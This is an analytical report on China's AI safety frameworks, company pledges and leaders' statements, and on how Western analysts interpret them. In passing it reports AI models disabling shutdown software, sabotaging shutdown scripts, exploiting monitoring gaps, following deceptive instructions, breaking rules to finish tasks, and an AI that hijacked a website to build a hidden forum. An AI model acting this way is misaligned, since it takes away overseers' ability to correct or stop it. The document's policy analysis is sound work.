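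The law also explains part of the gap. The institute links the fuller Western frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, which have no Chinese counterpart. Without those deadlines, more Western companies might look like Mistral. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether American executives worry more about frontier risk than Chinese ones do, and a better guide to what each government asks for.

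### The Shanghai framework

Chinese companies lack thresholds even though they have a Chinese example to follow. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, sets two lines for each kind of danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen the safeguards and control how people use the model. The red line marks an intolerable risk, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment.

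Evaluators classify a model by the environment it runs in, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. A model that can copy itself is much less dangerous on a sealed-off computer than on one with access to a bank account and rented servers, so evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same capability.

The laboratory and its partners then applied the lines to a range of Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, where routine precautions are enough, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The evaluators could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and they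 wanted more detailed work before drawing a firmer conclusion.

According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted how close its work had come to British and American evaluations. The article still described Chinese evaluation work as far less mature overall.

The results are now old, and models have improved a great deal since July 2025. A later update of the evaluation added new settings, including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that using it may not make agents less safe.

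For judging the companies, the evaluation's existence matters more than its results. In mid-2025 a state-backed Chinese laboratory tested models for self-replication and published its findings without visible trouble from the authorities. That makes it less likely that Z.ai or DeepSeek is silent because the subject is politically off limits. A company that wanted to fulfil the Seoul commitments could also have adopted the laboratory's lines instead of writing its own. A year later the institute still found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

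### What silence can show

Z.ai promised to publish a framework and had not done so by June 2026, so it had not kept that promise, even if it has an excellent internal policy.

A missing test result is much weaker evidence, because a company may test its models without publishing the results. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. DeepSeek didn't publish the results. If the report is right, the company was doing more than its public documents suggest, and the F that the Future of Life Institute later gave it for risk assessment reflects its openness more than its caution. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, so it often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges that the companies it studied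 may have run tests privately.

A company could have good reasons to keep such tests private. A detailed report on how far a model can help someone make a pathogen might be useful to that person, and the Seoul text lets companies share such details with their government instead of the public. Z.ai's reported policy of notifying regulators would fit that arrangement. These reasons can justify withholding details, but not the fact that the company ran a test or roughly what it concluded. OpenAI and Anthropic publish that much about biological risks with each major model.

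In China, the absence of published safety results is weak evidence that the results were bad. Developers there published matching safety results for only 31 of 857 releases, so many harmless results must be unpublished too, assuming that companies ran the tests at all. The evidence would be stronger if most companies published and one held back, since a company with good results would want to share them.

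Outsiders can fill some of the gap by running tests. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI safety group found in October 2026 that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. But the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. It could also exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. TC260 had warned of resistance to shutdown the month before, in framework 3.0.

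If DeepSeek privately tests for loss of control, either its tests missed this behaviour or the company knew about it and released the model anyway. If it doesn't run such tests, an outside group had to find the problem after the release. The AIIA commitments allow all three possibilities.

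## What did China analysts conclude from these passages and pledges?

Most foreign analysts interpreted these documents before anyone could check whether the companies had kept their promises, so they had to judge from wording, authorship and timing. Nearly all accept that Chinese experts know about frontier risk, and none treats the texts as proof that China would accept limits on its own AI. They disagree about whether the leadership is worried and whether the state will act.

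### The view just before framework 1.0

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Thirteen days before TC260 published framework 1.0, he wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) that it had long been unclear whether Chinese scientists and policymakers shared Western fears of extreme AI risks, but that there was now "mounting evidence" that they did. He has returned to the question several times since.

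In this account, the concern began among elite scientists and later reached the Party leadership. In 2021 Wen Gao, a dean at Peking University and the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, argued in a co-written paper that AI systems that improve themselves far beyond human ability would by default lead to catastrophe. Other prominent computer scientists voiced concern after ChatGPT came out, and in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

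The Party put that sentence in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards. A separate section deals with online content. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, similar to industrial disasters, and not chatbots giving politically awkward answers.

The main difficulty with this reading, as Sheehan pointed out, is that the Party's official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not frontier risk. Public security would also cover a series of accidents with self-driving cars. The placement therefore rules out one meaning of *anquan* but doesn't show which of the others the Party intended.

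Sheehan thought creating an AI safety institute would be an even stronger signal of concern about frontier risk, and that the institute's mission and powers would reveal the government's priorities. China launched CnAISDA six months later, but it lacked the powers that would have made it strong evidence of that concern.

### Concordia AI on the early texts

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, from autumn 2024, credits framework 1.0 with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks". That description is generous if it covers only the single sentence on loss of control, but fairer if it includes the passages on weapons and cyberattacks. The newsletter also notes that the countermeasures mostly don't target these risks, so overall it found awareness of them but little sign of action.

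Other commentators that month instead admired China for its narrow laws on known risks. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) recommended that American regulators copy those laws, and called the existential dangers "far-off".

By April 2025, Concordia AI had more evidence from TC260's draft standards plan, which covered 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control and agents. One was a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone had started writing it. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter that TC260 intended to address frontier risks.

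It also summarized four Chinese commentaries on framework 1.0 in a journal that a state cybersecurity body oversees. One commentator highlighted the provisions on keeping AI under human control. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national lab, called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. So at least some Chinese experts took that short sentence seriously.

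Concordia AI was similarly hopeful about the AIIA commitments, because CAICT had asked the signatories for details, which suggested that it seriously intended to implement them. Following up with 17 companies takes more effort than publishing a pledge, but CAICT could have been just as interested in how the companies protect customer data as in how they manage frontier risk.

The strongest objection to the newsletter's optimism is that plans are easy to make, and the order in which officials carry them out is better evidence of their priorities. The labelling standards came first, and no binding rule on loss of control has followed. In early 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* described TC260's new working group dedicated to AI safety as a sign that the issue had become a higher priority, and listed an updated standards plan as the next development to watch for.

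The same issue has better evidence of action. In February 2026 CAICT overhauled the benchmark it uses to test the safety of AI models, giving significantly more attention to frontier risks. Evaluators can use a benchmark straight away, although CAICT anonymizes most results.

Concordia AI has a stake in Chinese concern being real, since it promotes international cooperation on AI safety and helped write the Shanghai framework. But it also publishes discouraging results. In May 2026, it reported in *AI Safety in China* on results from its own testing platform, under the headline that misuse safeguards were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates".

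Its founder, Brian Tse, made the most forceful public case for Chinese concern. Tse (2025), in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, attacked the argument that America needn't bother with AI safety because China doesn't. Time published Tse's article on 13 August 2025, a month before framework 2.0. According to Tse, Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite for speed, and the article gives several kinds of evidence:

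- Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session on AI.
- China's emergency response plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and had recently removed over 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.
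- The number of Chinese technical papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year.

The papers show that researchers care about frontier safety, and the study session suggests that Xi thinks AI carries serious risks of some kind. The removals and standards show that regulators are willing to act against companies, but nothing in the list connects them to frontier risk. The required assessments mostly test for forbidden content. The evidence as a whole refutes the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety at all, but it doesn't show that a Chinese regulator would stop a company from releasing a model that resists shutdown.

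### Did Chinese companies converge with Western ones?

In January 2025, a month after the AIIA commitments appeared, Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, concluded from them that there was "a surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards among leading developers in the United States and China. Singer's main evidence was the commitments' similarity to the Seoul text. Singer argued that if more Chinese companies signed in Paris and published safety frameworks, companies could build informal international rules while their governments failed to agree on any. Two more companies signed but did not publish frameworks.

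Alex Colville made the most direct rebuttal in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which calls the convergence "imagined". Colville argues that the signatories and their Western readers mean different things by "safety". Ten of the 17 companies helped with the CAC's standards on generative AI, in preparation since at least February 2024. The companies therefore knew what the regulator meant by AI safety when they signed the pledge that December.

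A Western reader of the AIIA pledge might take "red-teaming" to mean testing whether a model will help with bioweapons or shows signs of deception. Under the standards, red-teaming requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which companies must update at least once a month. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first among the risks that the questions cover. A company that ran these tests could honestly report that it had red-teamed its model.

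Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock answers about the government's good work and named no programmes, while Alibaba's model recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Colville takes this as a sign that political control comes first, and adds that this control is itself dangerous because AI could help authoritarian governments shape public opinion. On this view, the world might become less safe if a Chinese company got better at "AI safety".

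Colville is right that the pledge's wording doesn't establish what companies test for. But the chatbot answers show only that Chinese companies obey the content rules, which Singer had not denied. Colville also presents Singer's phrase "strong similarity" as a claim about how the two AI communities think, when Singer was describing the two sets of commitments.

Two of the scientists who worked on the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville takes their involvement as a sign that the standards reflect the Chinese understanding of safety. It could also support the other side, because it shows that people who know about frontier risk belong to the groups that write China's standards.

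Chinese AI companies might believe in frontier risk and still do little about it. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a collection of expert interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics describes them as fast followers that leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American labs and expect to use the results. A company with that attitude could sign a safety pledge sincerely and then wait for someone else to do the research.

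### Two readings in one week

In October 2025 Singer co-wrote two articles, published two days apart, that differ noticeably in tone. In the first, for AI Frontiers, Karson Elmgren, Singer and Oliver Guest found that experts' concern about AI risks can cross borders, and called the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations a promising signal. But they judged frontier safety "a secondary priority" for China, behind AI development and economic growth, and saw little substantive action. They also warned readers not to mistake progress from a low starting point for a high level of concern.

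In the second, Sheehan and Singer concluded from framework 2.0 that Beijing "may be giving real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric on safety". Their reason was that TC260 had gone "deeper into the technical weeds" of risks and countermeasures. A government that only wants to sound responsible can call for safe AI without working out how to grade risks or when a circuit breaker should trigger.

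The two conclusions are compatible. Elmgren, Singer and Guest were writing mainly about CnAISDA and the company pledges, and they don't discuss framework 2.0. That is the best objection to their reading, because CnAISDA exists mostly to talk to foreigners and is a poor measure of China's domestic action. Their point about the unkept Seoul promises doesn't depend on CnAISDA, though, and it has held up.

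Sheehan and Singer's inference has a different weakness. A committee of specialists can easily add technical detail to a non-binding text, and the second edition could be more detailed because its drafters had learned more, whether or not the leadership was more worried. Sheehan and Singer hedge the inference with "may", and they write that China still gives development opportunities more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They expected content controls to remain the top priority in binding rules.

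The *International AI Safety Report 2026* highlighted framework 2.0 for its structured guidance on categories of risk and countermeasures, according to China Daily. Reading the framework this way doesn't require working out what China thinks, because guidance can be useful to a company whatever the motives of the officials who approved it.

### Whose control?

Sheehan and Singer noted in passing that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. A similar idea is central to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026). Channing Lee is director for global partnerships at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization that works on technological competition. Lee grants that Chinese policy recognizes loss of control as a risk, but asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for human control over AI.

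In Lee's account, the American debate is about safety and speed, or how fast models should advance relative to our ability to test and secure them, while the Chinese debate is about control and speed. The immediate worry in China is that the spread of AI will weaken the Party's command of information, data and social order. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC push for control, and the industrial policy ministries push for speed. The government's "AI+" plan aims to raise the adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials who must meet these targets have little reason to argue for holding back a promising model.

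Lee's clearest evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six categories of AI risk. Chen began with political security, warning of hostile forces that use fake audio and video for "public-opinion warfare". He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing AI development.

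Lee contrasts these bureaucracies with a smaller frontier-risk community, which includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and academics who take part in international initiatives. This community appears to have far less authority. Lee also thinks companies worry more about breaking the rules on political content, which could endanger their business, than about any future capability threshold.

Chen's essay is weaker evidence than Lee suggests, because political security is part of the minister's job. We would expect Chen to put it first even if other parts of the government were alarmed about runaway AI. The CAC also complicates Lee's argument because, as Lee acknowledges, it belongs to the powerful control camp but supervises TC260. TC260 therefore issued its warnings about models that resist shutdown under the guidance of one of the strongest bureaucracies. A better argument for Lee's conclusion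 is that the CAC has not used its binding powers to address loss of control.

It is also unclear which text Lee meant. Lee's link for the loss-of-control passages in the CAC's "latest governance framework" leads to a Chinese news report dated 1 September, two weeks before framework 3.0 came out. Lee may therefore have meant another document, perhaps the one behind Concordia AI's 10 September headline that China's AI regulator "flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

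*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". If so, foreigners can't take a lack of public alarm as a sign that Chinese people are relaxed about AI. The expert commentaries that foreigners read have also come through the same system of control.

Samm Sacks, of New America and Johns Hopkins University, discussed the same essay by Chen and reached a different conclusion. In a November Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan republished in Arabic, Sacks (2026) wrote that party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation. But Sacks objects to the idea that American researchers want to protect humanity while China only wants to protect the Communist Party. Sacks argues that this idea ignores the range of views in China and gives Americans an excuse to block safeguards at home.

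On frontier risk, Sacks points to a September 2026 report linked to the CAC that a reader could mistake for an American or European safety memo. It covers both attacks on power, transport and health systems and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it calls for evaluations before deployment. Sacks describes it as a follow-up to framework 3.0.

As evidence of action, Sacks cites rules on companion chatbots strict enough that some companies pulled their products from app stores, and a ruling by China's highest court that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm. These measures place a real burden on companies, but they address ordinary harms to users. The report and the framework are about frontier risk, but neither is binding. Sacks shows that China acts on some AI risks and that its experts discuss frontier risk, but whether China will act on frontier risk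 remains an open question.

### Reading Xi's vocabulary

Analysts have also looked for links between the frameworks and Xi's statements. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the way the international AI safety community does. One possible sign was Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, which might reflect concern about flaws in the models' design.

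TC260 uses the same two Chinese words, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生), to label the first and last of its three risk categories. Xi, or a speechwriter, may simply have used the standard terms. That would make the phrase weaker evidence that Xi is personally worried, but it would suggest that the committee's vocabulary had reached China's top leadership.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the speech. Lu's explanation was that while Chinese models lagged, their makers and regulators could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, Lu said, China needs to engage with international concerns to be a credible leader. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. If Lu's explanation is right, we would expect stronger language on frontier risk from 2025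 onwards even if no leader had become more afraid.

### Reactions to framework 3.0

*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that, on the day TC260 released framework 3.0, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman sharply rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for an essay on AI risk and the race between democracies and authoritarian states. Amodei had also called for worldwide pacing of frontier development. Many readers therefore learned of the framework in the same week as a Chinese refusal.

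The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes China as rejecting an American-led plan while "quietly" releasing its own framework. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said there that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That comment is good evidence of China's view of that proposal, but weaker evidence of its view of limits in general. China might well refuse a pause designed by its competitors but accept one it had helped write. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards, which suggests the same.

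Columnist Catherine Thorbecke has tried to resist what she calls the "cult-like deference" in warnings of an AI apocalypse. But in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites the framework's warning about a self-accelerating trend as a reason for the United States and China to slow the race and let companies and researchers share safety information directly. The Korea Times' summary of the column has TC260 warning that AI "may" show such a trend, which is milder than the Chinese text, where the trend has already appeared.

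Reporters who asked how people in China feel about runaway AI found less alarm than the framework might suggest. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Straits Times, that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This confidence fits badly with the reports of shutdown resistance and break-outs in framework 3.0. An internet blackout in China wouldn't reach a copy running on a server in another country.

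The Straits Times reported on the day of the release that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about. CNA, under the same headline a day later, added that these policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Both attitudes could exist in the same government, since people who believe they can govern a technology may prepare for accidents without thinking it needs to slow down.

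Two analyses published shortly before the release help explain why such a text might matter even without an agreement. A July commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the most important decisions will be made within each country, out of national and political self-interest. Talks can still make both countries' systems safer and give each side a better idea of what the other is doing.

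Chan (2026) argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese policymakers now genuinely believe in the dangers of climate change, and that they also need to see AI safety as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. Chan's best evidence on climate is that China is working to move away from coal, which it has in abundance. A country that cared only about energy security would have no reason to do that. The AI safety frameworks and pledges involve no comparable sacrifice. An equivalent in AI might be a regulator keeping a leading Chinese model off the market because its developer couldn't show that the model would accept shutdown.

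### What each analyst infers

| Analyst | Main evidence | Experts aware? | Leaders worried? | State acting on frontier risk? | Would accept limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, August 2024 | Scientists' statements, Party decision | Yes | Increasingly | Planned, details unclear | Binding agreement a long shot |
| Concordia AI, 2024 to 2026 | Framework 1.0, AIIA commitments, standards plans | Yes | Signs of rising priority | Preparing to | No inference |
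| Singer, January 2025 | AIIA commitments | Yes, in companies | No inference | Pledge could lead to rules | Companies might share informal rules |
| Colville, July 2025 | AIIA commitments, CAC standards | Not in dispute | Political control comes first | Acts on content | No inference |
| Tse, August 2025 | Leaders' statements, enforcement, research | Yes | Yes | Acts on AI safety broadly | No inference, but urges talks |
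| Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025 | CnAISDA, pledges | Yes | Secondary priority | Little so far | No inference |
| Sheehan and Singer, October 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Yes | Perhaps increasingly | Standards likely | Framework not groundwork for an agreement |
| Lee, September 2026 | Chen's essay, bureaucratic structure | Yes | Mainly about Party control | Frontier-risk community has little authority | No sign of a slowdown |
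| Sacks, November 2026 | CAC-linked report, framework 3.0, other rules | Yes | Views vary | Acts on AI risks broadly | No inference |

The analysts agree on the facts more than their headlines suggest. Sacks and Sheehan agree with Lee and Colville that political content dominates China's binding AI rules, and Lee agrees with Concordia AI that loss of control appears in official texts. Much of their disagreement is about which of these facts to emphasize. Tse and Sacks were answering Americans who say that China doesn't care, so they needed only a few good counterexamples. Colville and Lee needed only to show a difference in priorities, because they were answering people who think that China shares Western concerns.

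### Who changed their view?

Singer's view of the companies changed most clearly. In January 2025, Singer thought the pledges looked like a consensus that might grow at the Paris summit. By October, after the summit's deadline for safety frameworks had passed, Elmgren, Singer and Guest reported that no Chinese signatory had kept its Seoul promises.

Concordia AI, by contrast, became more positive about TC260's work. In 2024 it noted a lack of suitable countermeasures, in 2025 it saw an intention to write standards, and in 2026 it saw a rising priority. Each change in its assessment followed an action by TC260, although none of those actions required companies to do anything.

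Sheehan's view is harder to classify. In August 2024 Sheehan wrote that evidence was "mounting" that China shared the concerns. By October 2025 Sheehan was calling Chinese rhetoric on safety up to then "predominantly symbolic", which sounds more skeptical, but allowed that this might be changing. In the interviews that Thompson published in September 2026, Sheehan said that Americans interpret every AI advance as a sign of whether artificial general intelligence is close, while China's political leaders don't start from that conclusion. This is consistent with the 2024 article, because a leader can accept that AI might one day escape control without believing that it will happen soon. Such a leader would probably feel less urgency.

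Thompson recalls that several AI experts used to insist that neither China's government nor its labs were seriously trying to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. They have become less certain since a leaked transcript from May 2026 showed how committed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is to building artificial general intelligence. If the labs want to build such systems, their safety pledges matter more than they did when most observers thought the labs were only making cheaper chatbots.

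In November 2026 the Party's theory journal published an essay on AI and human survival, the latest evidence of the leadership's views. Sheehan reacted to it more strongly than to any of the frameworks. He called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

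## Do China's leaders say and do the same elsewhere?

TC260 ranks well below China's leadership. Its warnings would be better evidence of the leaders' views if they gave similar warnings to other audiences, and better evidence of China's intentions if the government acted as though it believed them. Statements from higher up also have more effect within China, because officials treat a decision of the Party's Central Committee or a speech by Xi Jinping as an instruction but can treat a TC260 framework as advice.

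### From the Third Plenum to Xi's speech

The highest-ranking and oldest text comes from the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting at which the Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. TC260 published framework 1.0 two months later, but said it was implementing a different text, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The plenum's call still shows that the leadership backed AI safety of some kind before the first framework came out. But the call is one clause long and names no danger, so it doesn't change how to read the passages on loss of control.

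Xi was more specific at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), published by Xinhua, he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He said these systems should prevent abuse and malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Xi had given the Politburo nearly the same list of systems in April 2025, but it was unclear then whether he meant runaway AI or fake videos. In Shanghai he named preventing abuse and keeping human control as separate goals, which suggests that by "control" he meant more than preventing misuse. He may still have meant something fairly ordinary, such as having a doctor or judge make the final decision, since he had asked earlier in the speech how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions.

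Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua published a commentary on the speech, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). It quotes Xi as saying that measures against *shikong*, loss of control, must improve in good time, though it doesn't give the occasion. So Xi has used the same word as TC260. But the commentary's examples of what could go wrong are mostly familiar problems: biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, people stuck in information bubbles, and misuse of data. Xinhua also reassures readers that keeping AI controllable doesn't mean shackling it.

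Xi's speech strengthens the evidence from framework 2.0 more than the evidence from framework 3.0. TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in framework 2.0 in September 2025, ten months before Xi spoke in Shanghai, so the drafters can't have copied his speech. His words suggest that the principle has support far above the committee. The matching principle in framework 3.0 came two months after the speech and closely follows Xi's sentence. Drafters have a strong reason to repeat a leader's phrase whatever they think of the risk, so we shouldn't count the speech and that principle as two independent signs of concern.

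In Shanghai, Xi promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes, set up AI application centres with six regional organizations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Outsiders can check whether China keeps these commitments, but none of them reduces the risk of a model escaping its developer's control. The speech is therefore further evidence that the leadership accepts human control as a goal, but no evidence that the state will spend money or restrain companies to achieve it.

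### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Chen starts with Xi's guidance on AI, whose first item is that AI is a strategic industry. In Cowhig's English version, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". This is close to TC260's ordering of the two.

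Chen then lists six categories of risk, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces in Chinese:

| Chen's category | Examples | Frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict | No |
| Cyberattacks | Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber make it faster to find software flaws and attack critical infrastructure | Yes, through misuse |
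| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users give sensitive data to foreign AI products | No |
| Unequal development | Countries with an advantage in AI restrict exports and monopolize standards | No |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions, outdated laws | No |
| Warfare | Armed forces use AI for intelligence, decisions and targeting, as in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Partly, through use in weapons |

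None of the six is loss of human control. Chen comes closest under espionage, where he warns about open-source AI agents nicknamed "lobsters", which became a craze in China in early 2026. He worries that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions these agents have on a user's device. A human would still control the agent in that scenario, but it would be an outsider instead of the user.

Chen's job explains why he put political security first. It explains less well why he left out runaway AI, because he discussed export controls and outdated laws, which are mainly other ministries' business. If the leadership regarded runaway AI as one of the main dangers, we would expect a minister writing a long survey of AI risks to mention it. A Bloomberg report, republished in Ukrainian as InternetUA's *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (2026),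 called the essay one of the clearest explanations so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and identified opinion warfare by hostile forces as Beijing's greatest concern.

The next day, TC260, the CAC's standards committee, published framework 3.0, which made preventing loss of control a principle. The minister's essay in the CAC's magazine had left loss of control out of its list of AI dangers. Because a minister outranks a standards committee, the essay weakens the idea that the frameworks express a priority shared across the top of the government, but not the evidence about the experts who wrote them.

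A news report from 17 September points slightly the other way. China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reported that Chen's ministry had disclosed details of AI "hijacking" a website and secretly building an "underground forum". The headline blames the AI, which suggests that the ministry is at least willing to tell the public when AI systems behave badly.

Chen wants a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warnings, and laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI, according to China Daily's summary of his proposals in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A law on research and development could cover models that a company has trained but not released, which TC260's grading scheme for applications may miss. Chen didn't propose the law for that reason, but officials who worried about runaway AI could use it.

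### An intelligence explosion in the Party's theory journal

The strongest statement came in an essay published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the journal the Party uses to explain its theory to its officials. Its author wrote that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the term (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". That reading suggests less dramatic speed, but the author would still be warning of a threat to human survival.

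The *Qiushi* author's argument is closer to the one Western AI safety researchers make than anything in framework 1.0 or 2.0. In those editions, TC260 wrote that AI might become self-aware and compete with humanity for power, but didn't explain why it would. The *Qiushi* author argues that a system that becomes much more capable may pursue goals its developers never intended, and that people may be in its way. Framework 3.0 describes a small version of the same problem, in which models break rules to finish a task.

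Matt Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But as jacquesthibs notes, readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a policy shift, and its author doesn't call for slowing down. Both views can be correct, because Sheehan's is about the wording and where it appeared, and a theory journal can publish a frightening scenario without any change in government policy.

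A theory article published on 1 December in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, gives some support to the contrary view. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) opens by describing safety and controllability as an increasingly important condition for AI's high-quality development, and quotes Xi's July speech for authority. This is the familiar position that control helps development go well. If the leadership had decided in November that AI might end humanity, the article would probably have opened differently two weeks later.

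Still, the essay supports reading the frameworks as evidence of concern more than any of the earlier statements do. The editors of *Qiushi* would be unlikely to print a scenario about human survival if the leadership considered such talk an American scare story. The essay is also written for Party officials at home, whom there is little diplomatic reason to impress. The timing leaves some doubt, since Xi was due to meet Donald Trump three days later and the two were expected to discuss AI. The government might have welcomed the essay as a way to look serious before the meeting.

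### Beijing rejects a slowdown

The clearest opportunity to act on such fears had come two months earlier, on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. The Chinese foreign ministry responded with a warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in The News International. The state newspaper Global Times called the idea a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

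Amodei's terms would have been hard for any Chinese government to accept because, from Beijing's point of view, he was asking China to agree to remain behind in AI. He wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and continued to support export controls on advanced chips. Some analysts already regard those controls as a slowdown that America imposes on China alone.

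Amodei runs a company, and the American government was not offering to slow down, so Beijing would have had no American government to make the agreement with if it had said yes. Two days before Amodei's proposal, Trump told reporters that he wasn't worried at all about AI causing human extinction. According to *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a CNBC report, he was worried about losing the AI race, in which he put America about a year ahead.

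The refusal is therefore very weak evidence. The word "fearmongering" is slightly stronger evidence, and it weakens the case that China's leaders are concerned. The ministry could have agreed that the danger was real and rejected Amodei's terms. Instead it disparaged the warning on the same day that TC260 published reports of models sabotaging their own shutdown scripts. Diplomats may not have read the framework, or may have cared more about the remark on autocracies than about AI.

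Chinese state media allow discussion of slowing AI development. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which a People's Daily commentator interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that slowing down a little to make AI safe was better than chasing fast results that might put humanity in irreversible danger. He added that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. Zeng doesn't speak for the government, but the interview is some evidence that Beijing objected to this particular slowdown rather than to slowing down in general.

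According to The News International, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. Wagner cited framework 3.0, which has passages on agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The American commentator Noah Smith was less reassured. On the day of the refusal, he wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that "we need to make CHINA properly scared".

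### Why a frightened government might still refuse

A government can fear losing control of AI and still have good reasons to reject a slowdown proposed by a rival. The danger depends on what both countries do, and each can be sure only of its own behaviour. If China slows down and America doesn't, someone may still build a dangerous system, and China would have given up its position in the race for little added safety.

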